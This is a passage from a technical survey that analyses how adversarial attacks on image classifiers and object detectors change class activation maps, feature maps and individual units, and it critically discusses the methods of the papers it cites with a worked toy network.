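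A final ReLU would hide the fall from −2 to −3, which is a third of the suppression. Drawing only the map of the predicted class would be more misleading. The attack changes the heights of the peaks but not their positions, so the dog map peaks at top left and the cat map at bottom right both before and after it. If only the dog map were drawn for the clean image and only the cat map for the attacked one, the evidence would seem to have moved across the picture.

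In a network of this kind, the mean of each map equals its logit. An attack that reverses the order of two logits must therefore change at least one of their maps, which puts a lower bound on the total map discrepancy. This is a good reason to check the maps for both labels, even when the map of the predicted class looks normal.

### Testing one region at a time

The maps show where the evidence changed in the last convolutional layer, but not which part of the perturbation changed it, because each cell of a late map depends on a large patch of the image. Xu and colleagues test the effect of each part by removing the perturbation from one region of 13 by 13 pixels at a time. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size of Inception v3, has 529 such regions, in a 23 by 23 grid.

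Let $\delta_i$ be the part of the perturbation that lies in region $i$. Subtracting it from the attacked image restores the clean pixels in that region and leaves the rest of the perturbation in place. The network then processes the result, and the analyst records two changes:

$$d_{0,i} = \max\big(z^{t_0}(x'-\delta_i) - z^{t_0}(x'),\ \xi\big), \qquad d_{t,i} = \max\big(z^{t}(x') - z^{t}(x'-\delta_i),\ \xi\big)$$

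The first is how far the true label's logit recovers, and the second is how far the target label's logit falls. The small positive number $\xi$ replaces results that are zero or negative. The sum $s_i = d_{0,i} + d_{t,i}$ measures how much the region matters to the attack. The promotion-suppression ratio compares the two parts:

$$r_i = \log_2\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}$$

Xu and colleagues call a region promotion-dominated if $r_i$ is above 1, meaning the target logit changes more than twice as much as the true logit. They call it suppression-dominated if $r_i$ is below −1, and balanced in between. For example, if removing the perturbation from a region lowers the target logit by 1.0 and raises the true logit by 0.4, the ratio is $\log_2 2.5 \approx 1.32$, so the region is promotion-dominated. Xu and colleagues chose these cut-offs to make the pictures easy to read, and other values would work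 too.

The ratio does not measure how large the effect is. Suppose $\xi$ is 0.001 and a region leaves the true logit unchanged and raises the target logit by 0.01. Its ratio is about 3.3, much higher than in the previous example, although its effect on the target logit is a hundred times smaller. The ratio therefore makes sense only together with $s_i$. Xu and colleagues leave out the least sensitive regions when they lay the ratios over a map.

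Xu and colleagues' pictures link the two methods. When the Carlini-Wagner attack changes the label of the Japanese spaniel image to "bullfrog", the suppression-dominated regions lie on the dog's face, where the clean image's map for "Japanese spaniel" is bright. The promotion-dominated regions match the bright part of the attacked image's map for "bullfrog". When the target label changes to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer", the promotion-dominated regions change too. In a photograph that contains both a hamster and a cup, an attack from "hamster" to "cup" suppresses the evidence for "hamster" at the hamster and promotes the evidence for "cup" at the cup. For several photographs of bald eagles with the target label "hen", most of the perturbation on the eagle is balanced between suppression and promotion. Xu and colleagues explain that when the regions for the two labels overlap, changing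 the same pixels can both suppress the original label and promote the target label.

The toy network shows a limit of the test. Suppose one region of the perturbation changed channel 1 and another changed channel 2. Restoring the first region gives activations of 8 and 6, with logits of 1.25 for "dog" and 1.9 for "cat". The true logit recovers by 0.5, but the target logit rises instead of falling, so the region is suppression-dominated. Restoring the second region gives activations of 6 and 4, with logits of 1.0 and 1.3. The true logit recovers by 0.25 and the target logit falls by 0.5. The ratio is 1, and the region still counts as balanced.

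The label remains "cat" in both cases. Either half of the perturbation is enough to cause the error, so removing only one does not correct it. The test measures how much a region contributes to the logits, not whether the attack would fail without that region.

### Regions that act together

Regions can also depend on each other. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied this directly. For example, a unit might have activation $\max(0, a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ come from two regions of the perturbation and both equal 0.8. Together they produce an activation of 0.6, but either one alone produces 0. Removing them one at a time therefore credits each with 0.6, which adds up to twice their actual contribution. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a region's contribution over every order in which the regions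 can be added, and gives each of them 0.3.

Wang and colleagues used Shapley values to split a perturbation into components. They repeatedly merged neighbouring blocks of pixels that interacted strongly, so the components were roughly independent. They then removed one component at a time and compared the changes in the true label's logit and the target's logit. If the true label's logit changed more, they counted the component as mainly lowering that logit, and otherwise as mainly raising the target's. This comparison ignores the sign of each change, so it could misclassify a component that raised the true label's logit.

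This test covered three ResNets of different depths and two datasets, one of birds (CUB200-2011) and one of everyday objects (Pascal VOC 2012). The table shows the percentage of components that mainly lowered the true label's score. The adversarially trained networks had learned from correctly labeled adversarial examples.

| Images and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
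| Birds, normal training | 62.8 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
| Birds, adversarial training | 77.9 | 68.4 | 82.8 |
| Objects, normal training | 34.9 | 43.8 | 31.6 |
| Objects, adversarial training | 55.3 | 63.1 | 48.2 |

Adversarial training raised the share in all six comparisons. With normal training, promotion dominated on the everyday objects in all three networks, but on the birds only in ResNet-34. The balance between promotion and suppression under the same attack can therefore vary with the training, dataset and network, so a result from one network may not hold for another.

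The components often didn't match anything recognisable. In a photograph of a girl, one component covered her neck, her hair and some patches with no obvious meaning. The picture of the spaniel is tidier, with suppression falling on the dog's face. A square grid may miss such scattered groups because it tests each square separately.

Wang and colleagues also tested which regions matter most to an attack. They divided each image into 8 by 8 regions, let the attack change only some of them, and recorded how large the perturbation then had to be. A region is important if letting the attack change it makes a smaller perturbation possible. The important regions were usually the most strongly perturbed ones for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but usually not for an iterative $L_\infty$ attack similar to PGD. In another photograph of a girl, the iterative attack spread its perturbation evenly over the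 image, but the important regions were mostly on her face.

The two attacks relied on similar regions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between their importance maps averaged 0.68 to 0.76 across three networks and four datasets, while the overlap between the strengths of their perturbations averaged only 0.47 to 0.67. Each average comes from just ten images, but the importance maps overlapped more than the perturbation strengths in all twelve combinations of network and dataset.

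### The interpretability score

A class activation map can also be compared with the perturbation itself. The interpretability score measures how much of the perturbation lies in the bright part of the map. It comes from *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Let $B$ be 1 wherever the map reaches a threshold and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta) = \frac{\|B \circ \delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

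where $\circ$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies in the bright region and 0 if none of it does. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the 70 per cent quantile of the map, so the bright region covers the top 30 per cent of the image.

A perturbation that has nothing to do with the map can still score well above 0. If it changes all $n$ values by the same amount $a$, the score is

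$$\frac{\sqrt{0.3\,n\,a^2}}{\sqrt{n\,a^2}} = \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$$

The score looks high because it is a square root. Its square is the share of the squared perturbation that falls inside the bright region. Here that share is 30 per cent, exactly the region's share of the image, so an analyst should compare a score with 0.55 rather than 0.

On 500 ImageNet examples, *Structured Adversarial Attack* reports average scores of 0.65 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.77 for StrAttack, which concentrates its changes in a few small blocks of pixels. If the bright region covers 30 per cent of the image, these scores mean that 42 and 59 per cent of the squared perturbation, respectively, falls inside it. The perturbation would then be about 1.3 times as strong inside the region as outside for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.8 times for StrAttack, which are real but moderate differences. This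 interpretation depends heavily on the threshold that defines the bright region. If the region covered 10 per cent of the image, an even perturbation would score only 0.32, and the same two scores would show much stronger concentration.

The value of 0.55 applies to a perturbation spread evenly over the image. A perturbation confined to one randomly placed spot scores 1 in 30 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.3, which makes the high score of a concentrated attack like StrAttack more notable. However, photographers usually put the main object near the centre, and both maps and perturbations may gather there for unrelated reasons. Scoring each perturbation against the map of a different image, or against a blob in the centre, would show how much of the overlap comes from this habit.

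Xu and colleagues applied the score on a larger scale, using 5,000 ImageNet examples and four attacks: the iterative form of FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, StrAttack, and EAD, a relative of the Carlini-Wagner attack that leaves many values unchanged. They ran the pixel-level tests on ResNet-101 and Inception v3 and report the interpretability scores for ResNet. StrAttack scored highest and iterative FGSM lowest, whether they used the clean image's map for the true label or the attacked image's map for the target label. It also made little difference whether the maps came from CAM, Grad-CAM++ or RISE, a method that measures the network's output score on randomly masked images. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, since the bright regions of different methods overlap a lot.

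Part of this ranking follows from the formula. Iterative FGSM changes almost every value by a similar amount, so it can't score much above 0.55, however the network responds to the perturbation. A low score therefore doesn't mean the attack works through other regions. In Wang and colleagues' photograph of the girl, an even perturbation would also have scored close to 0.55, although its effect depended mainly on her face.

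### Restricting where the attack can act

If the sensitive regions matter, an attack restricted to them should still succeed. Xu and colleagues tested this by excluding the least sensitive regions, which together accounted for 30 per cent of the total sensitivity, and rerunning each attack on the rest. The table gives their averages for ResNet-101. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values.

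| Attack | Values changed | Values changed, restricted | $L_2$ size | $L_2$ size, restricted | Success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 96.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 100% |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 100% |
| StrAttack | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 100% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack normally changes nearly every value, though many of the changes are tiny. The restricted version changed only 8 per cent of them, and its perturbation was barely larger. The sensitivity measure therefore found regions sufficient for the attack.

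Deleting the other changes from a finished perturbation, however, can make the attack fail. *Structured Adversarial Attack* reports that only 6.7 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner attack's adversarial examples still worked after their smallest changes were set to zero until as few values remained as StrAttack uses. An attack can compensate for the missing regions only if it is run again.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues let the attack change only the bright region of the clean image's map for the true label. In their example, a photograph of a flatworm with the target label "knot", this restriction raised StrAttack's peak distortion in any one region from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the original perturbation also promoted "knot" in a different part of the image, which the restricted attack could not change.

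The location of the region open to attack seems to have mattered more than its size. Less room could force any attack to make stronger changes, but area alone is unlikely to explain the result. The bright region covers 30 per cent of the image, whereas StrAttack restricted to sensitive regions changed on average only 7 per cent of the values, and its perturbation became smaller. The flatworm is only one example, though, and a test on many images with random regions of the same size would be more convincing.

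### Maps under pixel attacks and PGD

In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) compared PGD with a pixel attack, which changes a few pixels strongly, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They drew Grad-CAM maps of the clean and attacked images at the last convolutional layer, for the predicted class, the true class and the wrong class.

PGD changed the predicted class, but the attacked image's map for the wrong class stayed in the same region and looked much like the clean image's map for the true class. The attack strongly distorted the map for the true class. An analyst who compared only the maps for the predicted classes could have missed the attack. In the toy network, by contrast, the same comparison made the evidence appear to move.

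Under the pixel attack, the bright region for the predicted class moved either towards or away from the changed pixels. Most of this change was in the map for the wrong class, and the map for the true class changed little. So the pixel attack looks mostly like promotion, while PGD also involves clear suppression.

Kotyan and Vargas also made saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. The pixel attack shifted the bright area of these maps towards the changed pixels, while PGD spread it around the object. These maps are weaker evidence because they use guided backpropagation, whose output hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

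The Grad-CAM results also need some caution because Kotyan and Vargas, according to their formula, take the gradient of the class probability rather than the logit. Since probabilities add up to one, the signed maps of two classes that hold nearly all the probability are almost exact opposites. For the attacked toy image, the signed map for "dog" has 0.23 at top left and −0.43 at bottom right, and the map for "cat" has −0.23 and 0.43.

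They noticed that the map of one class sometimes moves away from a changed pixel while the map of another class concentrates on it, and they suggest that the network has learned complementary features. If their program follows the formula, softmax could produce the same pattern without any such features. Computing the maps from logits would show whether softmax causes it.

Kotyan and Vargas propose that each attack distorts the maps in its own way, which might explain why a defence can stop one attack and fail against another. They support this with example pictures but give no numerical distance between maps. The two attacks also differ in several ways, including how many pixels they change and whether they use gradients, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences causes the maps to differ.

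### Did the change in the map cause the error?

Researchers still often compare maps by eye. *STROKE* (October 2026), a paper on an attack that covers small parts of an image, shows Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50 for several examples. The bright regions generally lie on the main object in the clean images and often shift elsewhere after the attack. The map of the attacked image is for the new predicted class, so the shift reflects both the change of class and the attack's effect on the evidence.

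Even when the class stays the same, a large change in the maps does not always cause an error. Suppose a harmless change to the toy image raised the activations from 8 and 4 to 14 and 7. The cat map would then reach 7 at bottom right, higher than the 6 under the attack. But the logits would be 2.63 for "dog" and 2.45 for "cat", so the label would remain correct. Showing that a change in the map is typical of successful attacks also requires maps of failed attacks and of images with random noise of the same size.

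For CAM in a network with global average pooling, the average difference between the clean and attacked maps of the same class equals the change in that class's logit. The difference at each cell shows how much that cell contributed to the change, but not which pixels changed its activations. With Grad-CAM on a network such as VGG, the relationship is only approximate, because the channel weights can change between the two images.

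Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, use Grad-CAM only to locate evidence and write that it does not "establish causal contribution". Their attack adds a second object to the background of a picture, such as a minivan behind a cat when the target label is "ambulance". In two versions of this picture, the map for "ambulance" was brightest on the added vehicle, but the attack succeeded in only one. In the other, "ambulance" came third. The map located the evidence for "ambulance" in both cases but did not show whether that evidence was enough for the attack to succeed.

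Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the added object by painting its visible part white. They could do this in 1,163 images, and the target label's logit fell in 1,143 of them, so the object almost always contributed to that logit. The more of the object they covered, the more the logit tended to fall (rank correlation 0.77). But of the 1,130 attacks that had produced the target label, only 597 (52.8 per cent) stopped producing it once the object was covered.

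This test is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, but it has two weaknesses. A white rectangle is unusual in a photograph and could lower the logit by itself. Painting a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how much of the effect comes from the rectangle. The original test also removes both the object's ordinary appearance and any adversarial changes to it, so it can't separate their effects.

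When the attack adds only a small perturbation and the clean image is available, an analyst can avoid both problems by restoring the clean pixels, as Xu and colleagues do. To test a map, the analyst can restore the pixels in its bright region, then those in another region of the same size, and compare how often the true label returns. The reverse test adds only the perturbation from the bright region to the clean image and checks whether the label changes. Both tests are useful. In the toy network, restoring either half of the perturbed image leaves the error in place, but adding either half of the perturbation to the clean image is enough to change the label from dog to cat. The first test alone might therefore suggest that neither half matters.

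## Tracing the change through layers and units

The perturbation budget limits changes to the pixels but not to the feature maps, so a perturbation too faint to notice in a photograph can grow inside the network until the last layers respond to a different object. To find where this happens, researchers compare the feature maps of clean and attacked images, match the disturbed units to concepts people can name, or copy some feature-map channels from the attacked image into those of the clean one. Their results differ on which layers matter most, partly because each method measures a different kind of change.

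### Noise in the feature maps

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared feature maps from the middle of ResNet-50 for clean and attacked images. Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 256. In one example, it made the network label a digital clock "space heater". The clean image's feature map was active mainly on the informative parts, while the attacked image's map was also active in many places with no relevant content. They call this extra activity feature noise and, citing earlier work, write that it grows as the image passes through the network.

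Feature noise is easy to see, but Xie and colleagues found it difficult to compare between networks, because a different design or training method changes the size of all activations. Within one network, an analyst can divide the change by the size of the original activations, $\|A'-A\|/\|A\|$. In the toy network, the attack changes the two active values from 8 and 4 to 6 and 6, which gives 2.83/8.94, or about 0.32. This ratio makes layers with large and small activations easier to compare, but it counts all changes equally, whether or not they affect the logits.

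Xie and colleagues also tested the idea indirectly. If feature noise contributes to the error, filtering it out should make the network harder to fool. They added denoising blocks to ResNet-152, and the best of these used non-local means, which replaces the activations $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The function $f$ weights position $j$, typically by how similar its activations are to those at position $i$, and $C$ normalises the result. A 1 by 1 convolution then mixes the channels, and the block adds the output to its original input to preserve useful signals during filtering.

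All the networks in this test learned from attacked images. Under a 10-step PGD attack on ImageNet, ResNet-152 classified 52.5 per cent of images correctly without the blocks and 55.7 per cent with four of them. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 39.2 and 42.6 per cent. Most of the robustness therefore came from adversarial training. The extra weights don't explain the gain, because a block with only the 1 by 1 convolution did worse than every block with a filter. Filtering alone didn't help, since accuracy without the 1 by 1 convolution was 52.1 per cent, slightly below the network with no blocks. In a separate black-box test, simple local filters were not convincingly better than the block without a filter. The experiment moderately supports the idea that feature noise causes errors.

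Later defences were more selective. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the CAS and CIFS methods find the channels where unreliable features concentrate and suppress them separately for each image. Kim and colleagues objected that these features can still carry useful information, and proposed adjusting rather than discarding them.

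### Matching disturbed units to concepts

Feature noise does not reveal what the disturbed units normally respond to. Xu and colleagues investigated this by applying network dissection to attacked images. For unit $k$, $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where the activation is in the unit's top 5 per cent, and the overlap of this region with the labelled concepts shows what the unit responds to. They attack every image with untargeted PGD and measure how much the unit's region changes on average:

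$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|M_k(x) - M_k(x')\big\|_2$$

Since $M_k$ contains only zeros and ones, the norm is the square root of the number of pixels that switch on or off. On a 224 × 224 image, a region covering 5 per cent of the area has about 2,509 pixels. The norm is about 50 if the attack removes the region, and also if the region shifts so that half of it still overlaps its old position. The score therefore measures the amount of change but does not show whether the region was suppressed or moved.

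The threshold makes layers with different activation sizes comparable, but it also hides some changes. If a unit's threshold is 5 and an attack lowers its activation from 20 to 10, the region stays the same.

Xu and colleagues ranked the units in four layers of ResNet-152 by this score. They took the 10, 20, 30, 50, 80 and 100 most disturbed units in each layer and tested whether these overlapped with labelled concepts more than randomly chosen units did. In most of the 24 combinations of layer and group size, a random group would match or exceed the observed overlap less than 5 per cent of the time (p < 0.05). The link was clearer in the two deeper layers (1,024 and 2,048 units) than in the two shallower ones (256 and 512 units). Xu and colleagues suggest that changes in shallow layers may be too subtle for this method to detect.

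If there were no link, only about one of the 24 tests would fall below 0.05 on average. The groups overlap, so the tests are not independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. However, a small p-value does not mean the link is strong. P-values tend to shrink as the groups get larger, even if the average difference between disturbed and random units stays the same.

Xu and colleagues also define interpretability broadly, averaging each unit's overlap over all concepts, so a unit that overlaps weakly with many concepts can rank above one that detects a single concept. With four concepts, a unit that overlaps "lamp" by 0.12 and the others not at all scores 0.03, while a unit that overlaps all four by 0.04 scores 0.04. The result therefore shows that attacks disturb units that overlap with labelled concepts, but not that each of these units detects one clear concept.

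Two examples show the change in individual units. In an attack from "table lamp" to "studio couch", a shallow unit that responds to orange became less active, a drop that Xu and colleagues connect with the colour of lamplight. In the last convolutional stage, lamp units responded more weakly and sofa units more strongly. In an attack from "airliner" to "seashore", a shallow unit for blue responded to both images, since sky and sea are both blue. In the last stage, airplane units weakened and beach units strengthened. Promotion and suppression also appear in object-level representation, although the colour unit in the seashore example showed little of either.

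In *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025), an FGSM attack changed the predicted class of two CIFAR-10 images from "airplane" to "bird". In both images, the Grad-CAM map for the concept word "airplane" similarly became weaker.

Xu and colleagues also masked ten of the disturbed units in the last convolutional layer to test whether such units contribute to the error. The table shows the percentage of images the network classified correctly. The figures for attacked images are based on 1,000 test images.

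| Masked units | Clean images | 10-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| Ten random units | 77.0 | 40.5 | 14.3 |
| Ten sensitive, interpretable units | 75.9 | 60.1 | 33.6 |

Masking random units did not help, so the benefit came from the choice of units. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary. A strong PGD attack usually reduces an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero, so this attack was probably weak. They also do not specify whether PGD attacked the masked network or the original. If it attacked the original, an attacker who knew about the mask might do much better.

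### More features than units

Network dissection assigns each unit one main concept, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that single units often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space and stores more features than it has units by letting these directions overlap.

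Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit the overlap. If an attack changes feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, and the directions of feature $i$ and a target feature have the inner product $\epsilon_i$, the target feature appears to change by

$$\sum_i \delta_i\, \epsilon_i$$

If 50 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5, although each contributes only 0.01. An attacker can make all these contributions have the same sign so that they add up, even though a network can learn to suppress small accidental ones.

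Gorton and Lewis found that small models with 100 features and 20 hidden units were generally more vulnerable when they had more superposition, and that adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. They then examined ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The table gives the average number of active features across 100,000 images per condition.

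| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

FGSM added features mainly in the early layers, and by the last stage the number of features was almost back to its clean value. PGD had its largest effect in the last stage, where the number rose to 2.8 times the clean value. Gorton and Lewis infer that PGD, which takes many steps, makes better use of interference that builds up through the network.

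This is some of the clearest evidence that an attack's effect can grow with depth, but it does not prove that superposition is the cause. An autoencoder may activate extra features just because an input differs from its training data, so repeating the count on images with random noise would be a useful control. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability superposition explains, because they have no way to change it directly in a real network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to vulnerability, using toy models and public datasets.

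If the counts are right, PGD adds about 225 active features in the last stage. A few lamp and sofa units would then be only a small part of the change, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' earlier argument that meaning lies in the space of activations rather than in single units.

### Swapping channels between two images

Comparing activations shows which channels changed, but not which changes cause the error. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, tested this with a method they call Adversarial Intervention. They split the network after a chosen layer into a first part $g_A$ and a second part $g_B$, and compute the layer's feature maps for the clean image, $h = g_A(x)$, and the attacked image, $h' = g_A(x')$. They then replace a set $\Phi$ of the clean channels with their attacked versions:

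$$h^{\Phi}_k = \begin{cases} h'_k & \text{if } k \in \Phi \\ h_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Coppola and Lee pass the mixture through the second part of the network and record how far the logits move, $\|g_B(h^{\Phi}) - g_B(h)\|_2$, and how often the predicted label becomes wrong.

In the toy network, the clean logits are 1.5 for "dog" and 1.4 for "cat". Replacing only channel 1 gives 1.0 and 1.3, a distance of about 0.51 from the clean logits. Replacing only channel 2 gives 1.25 and 1.9, a distance of about 0.56. Either replacement changes the label to "cat", but channel 1 does so only by lowering logits, "dog" more than "cat", while channel 2 does so mostly by raising the "cat" logit.

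Coppola and Lee applied the method to the first convolutional layer of three networks, using only images that the networks classified correctly. Their main attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that depends less on the user's settings. It reduced accuracy to zero in every network when all channels were attacked. The table shows the largest drops in accuracy from swapping only a few channels.

| Images | Network | Channels swapped | Largest fall in accuracy |
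|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | Small four-layer network | 7 of 16 | More than 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 1 of 16 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 3 of 16 | 98% |
| Imagenette | EfficientNetV2 | 4 of 32 | More than 50% |

Swapping three of the 16 channels had little effect on the CIFAR-10 network for most of the 560 possible combinations. The harmful combinations contained the same channels that did the most damage when swapped alone. Coppola and Lee compared the combinations containing one channel with those containing another, leaving out any that contained both. The most harmful channels differed statistically significantly from the least harmful ones.

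Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's output. The channel combinations that moved the logits most under Auto-PGD also tended to move them most under these two attacks, but accuracy fell sharply only when they replaced nearly all the channels. They conclude that the attacks affect the network's internal representations in very different ways.

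A simpler explanation is that the Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump stop just inside the boundary of the wrong class, so leaving out a few channels may return the image to its true label. Auto-PGD can go further past the boundary, so the image may keep the wrong label even without those channels. Comparing the attacks at equal confidence in the wrong label would help distinguish these explanations.

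Coppola and Lee also found that channels whose filters have larger weights tend to be more vulnerable. They suggest that large weights amplify the adversarial noise, but they amplify the ordinary signal too, so amplification alone cannot explain the vulnerability.

The experiment identifies the first-layer channels through which the harmful part of the perturbation enters. Swapping all the channels in that layer reproduces the full attack because everything the later layers receive passes through it, so the results do not mean that the image turns into a different object there. They are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, in which the clearest changes in object units appear much later.

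*CausAdv* (2024) applies a related test to the last convolutional layer. It removes one filter at a time and calls the filter causal if the probability of the predicted class falls. In the toy network, removing channel 1 lowers the probability of "dog" for the clean image, while removing channel 2 raises it. For the attacked image, which the network classifies as "cat", only removing channel 2 lowers the probability of "cat", so the causal channel has changed from 1 to 2. Unlike swapping, this test does not need the clean image, but removing a whole channel also removes its normal response.

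### Comparing Grad-CAM maps layer by layer

Any change to an image will alter its maps somewhat, so a comparison needs a control. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to each image as well as an adversarial perturbation, matching the noise to the perturbation's mean and standard deviation. They created the attacks with DLFuzz, a testing tool designed to cause errors while activating as many units as possible. It found a successful attack for 48 per cent of their ImageNet images, and they scaled these perturbations to between 25 and 400 per cent of their original strength.

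For each convolutional layer of VGG-16, they computed Grad-CAM heatmaps $H$ of the clean image and the changed image, and compared them by cosine similarity:

$$G = \frac{H(x)\cdot H(x')}{\|H(x)\|\,\|H(x')\|}$$

Attacks changed the maps more than the matched noise did. The differences tended to grow with depth, with some fluctuation, and the first convolutional layer of the fifth and last block was especially sensitive. But that layer was sensitive to both attacks and random noise, and noise also had more effect in deeper layers, so greater change with depth is not by itself a sign of an attack.

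Cosine similarity does not depend on a map's overall strength. In the toy network, the ReLU leaves the dog's Grad-CAM map active only at the top left, both before and after the attack. The cosine similarity between the two maps is therefore exactly 1, even though the attack halves the dog logit. Tan and colleagues' printed heatmap formula uses the sign of the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, whereas standard Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to the activations. Their values may therefore not apply to standard Grad-CAM maps.

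Tan and colleagues call a layer compromised if an attack changes its map by more than the median change under Gaussian noise. They report that the probability of a layer being compromised is about 40 per cent for the weakest attacks and 80 per cent for attacks at more than twice the original strength. About half of the noisy images would also exceed the median by definition, so only the 80 per cent figure is evidence that attacks disturb the layer more than noise does. The effect of strength is also unclear, because they report larger changes at 25 per cent strength than at 200 or 400 per cent.

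The Gaussian noise matches the perturbation's strength but not its spatial pattern. Tan and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations usually form clusters, while the noise is spread evenly. This clustering could cause some of the difference between the effects of the perturbation and the noise. Adding a perturbation made for another image would be a useful second control, since it would keep a realistic pattern.

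Tan and colleagues conclude that deeper layers are more sensitive, but also write that perturbations "severely affect feature maps in shallow layers". They give no layer-by-layer measurements for the claim about shallow layers. Both statements could be true, because noise can be obvious in a shallow feature map without changing the broad shape of the heatmap. One of their two detectors uses the sensitive layer in the fifth block, and the other uses the network's third convolutional layer.

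### Are the dense layers mainly affected?

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin place the main effect even later, in the fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16. Their evidence is a pair of images whose Eigen-CAM maps hardly changed under DeepFool.

The dense layers receive only the output of the convolutional layers. If that output were identical for the clean and attacked images, the label would be the same too, so the attack must have changed the convolutional features. The claim can only mean that this change was small and that the dense layers amplified it.

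A stable Eigen-CAM map does not show that the change was small, either. As in the toy network, the map leaves out weaker components that can decide the label. The strongest component may not even affect the choice of class. For example, it might add 10 to every logit, while a weaker second component adds 1 to "dog" and subtracts 1 from "cat". Reversing the second component would then change the label from "dog" to "cat" and leave the map unchanged.

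The map can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the label. In the attacked toy image, both channels have an activation of 6, so neither is the stronger component. If channel 1 were at 6.1, the map would show the top left cell, as it does for the clean image. At 5.9, it would show only the bottom right cell. The network predicts "cat" in both cases, with almost the same logits.

The choice of attack also matters, because DeepFool's perturbations are very small and probably disturb the features less than PGD's do. Grad-CAM maps of the predicted class can change simply because the prediction does, so the changed maps are not strong evidence about the dense layers.

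Other work points to changes in the last convolutional layers. Xu and colleagues found changes in the object units of ResNet-152, and Gorton and Lewis found the largest increase in active features in the last stage of ResNet-18. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) also describes the last convolutional layer, which it says mostly holds object concepts, as vulnerable to attack. None of these results comes from DeepFool on VGG-16, so they do not test the claim directly. An analyst could test it by measuring the relative change in every layer of VGG-16, including the dense ones, and comparing it with the change caused by random noise of the same size.

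### Following an attack through an object detector

An object detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each and labels them. Because it has separate parts, researchers can check whether an attack changed which objects it finds, where it places them or how it labels them. *DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool that shows these parts side by side for a clean image and a version attacked with PGD.

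The tool uses Faster R-CNN, which has three main modules. A feature pyramid network produces feature maps at five scales, from P2, the finest, to P6, the coarsest. A region proposal network then estimates where objects are and how to adjust the boxes around them. Finally, the region-of-interest head scores the proposed boxes and assigns labels.

Vellaichamy and colleagues describe three attacked photographs:

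- In a picture of a kite, the object detector found several objects in the empty sky. The P2 feature map was active mainly on the kite in the clean image but had scattered activations in the attacked one. The region proposal network's map of likely objects also became active in the sky.
- In a picture of a train, the label stayed correct but the box moved. The P2 maps looked similar, and the clearest difference was in the region proposal network's box adjustments at P6. The active area was horizontal, like the train, in the clean image and tilted in the attacked one.
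- A bear kept its box but received the label "dog". The coarse map of likely objects hardly changed, while the finer map responded less to the bear's nose.

The kite example resembles the feature noise that Xie and colleagues found in ResNet-50. The train example shows that an attack can move a box without obviously changing the fine-scale features. The bear example is harder to interpret because Vellaichamy and colleagues write in one passage that the lower half of the bear's face is emphasised in both images, and in another that it is less emphasised after the attack.

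A single scale of the feature pyramid can also combine features from early and late layers. The network builds P2 from fine features of an early stage and information passed back from deeper ones, so scattered activity at P2 could have started in a deep layer. To locate its source, an analyst could replace the clean features with the attacked ones one stage at a time, as Coppola and Lee do with channels, and check which replacements make the false objects appear.

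## Detecting an attack from one map or from feature activations

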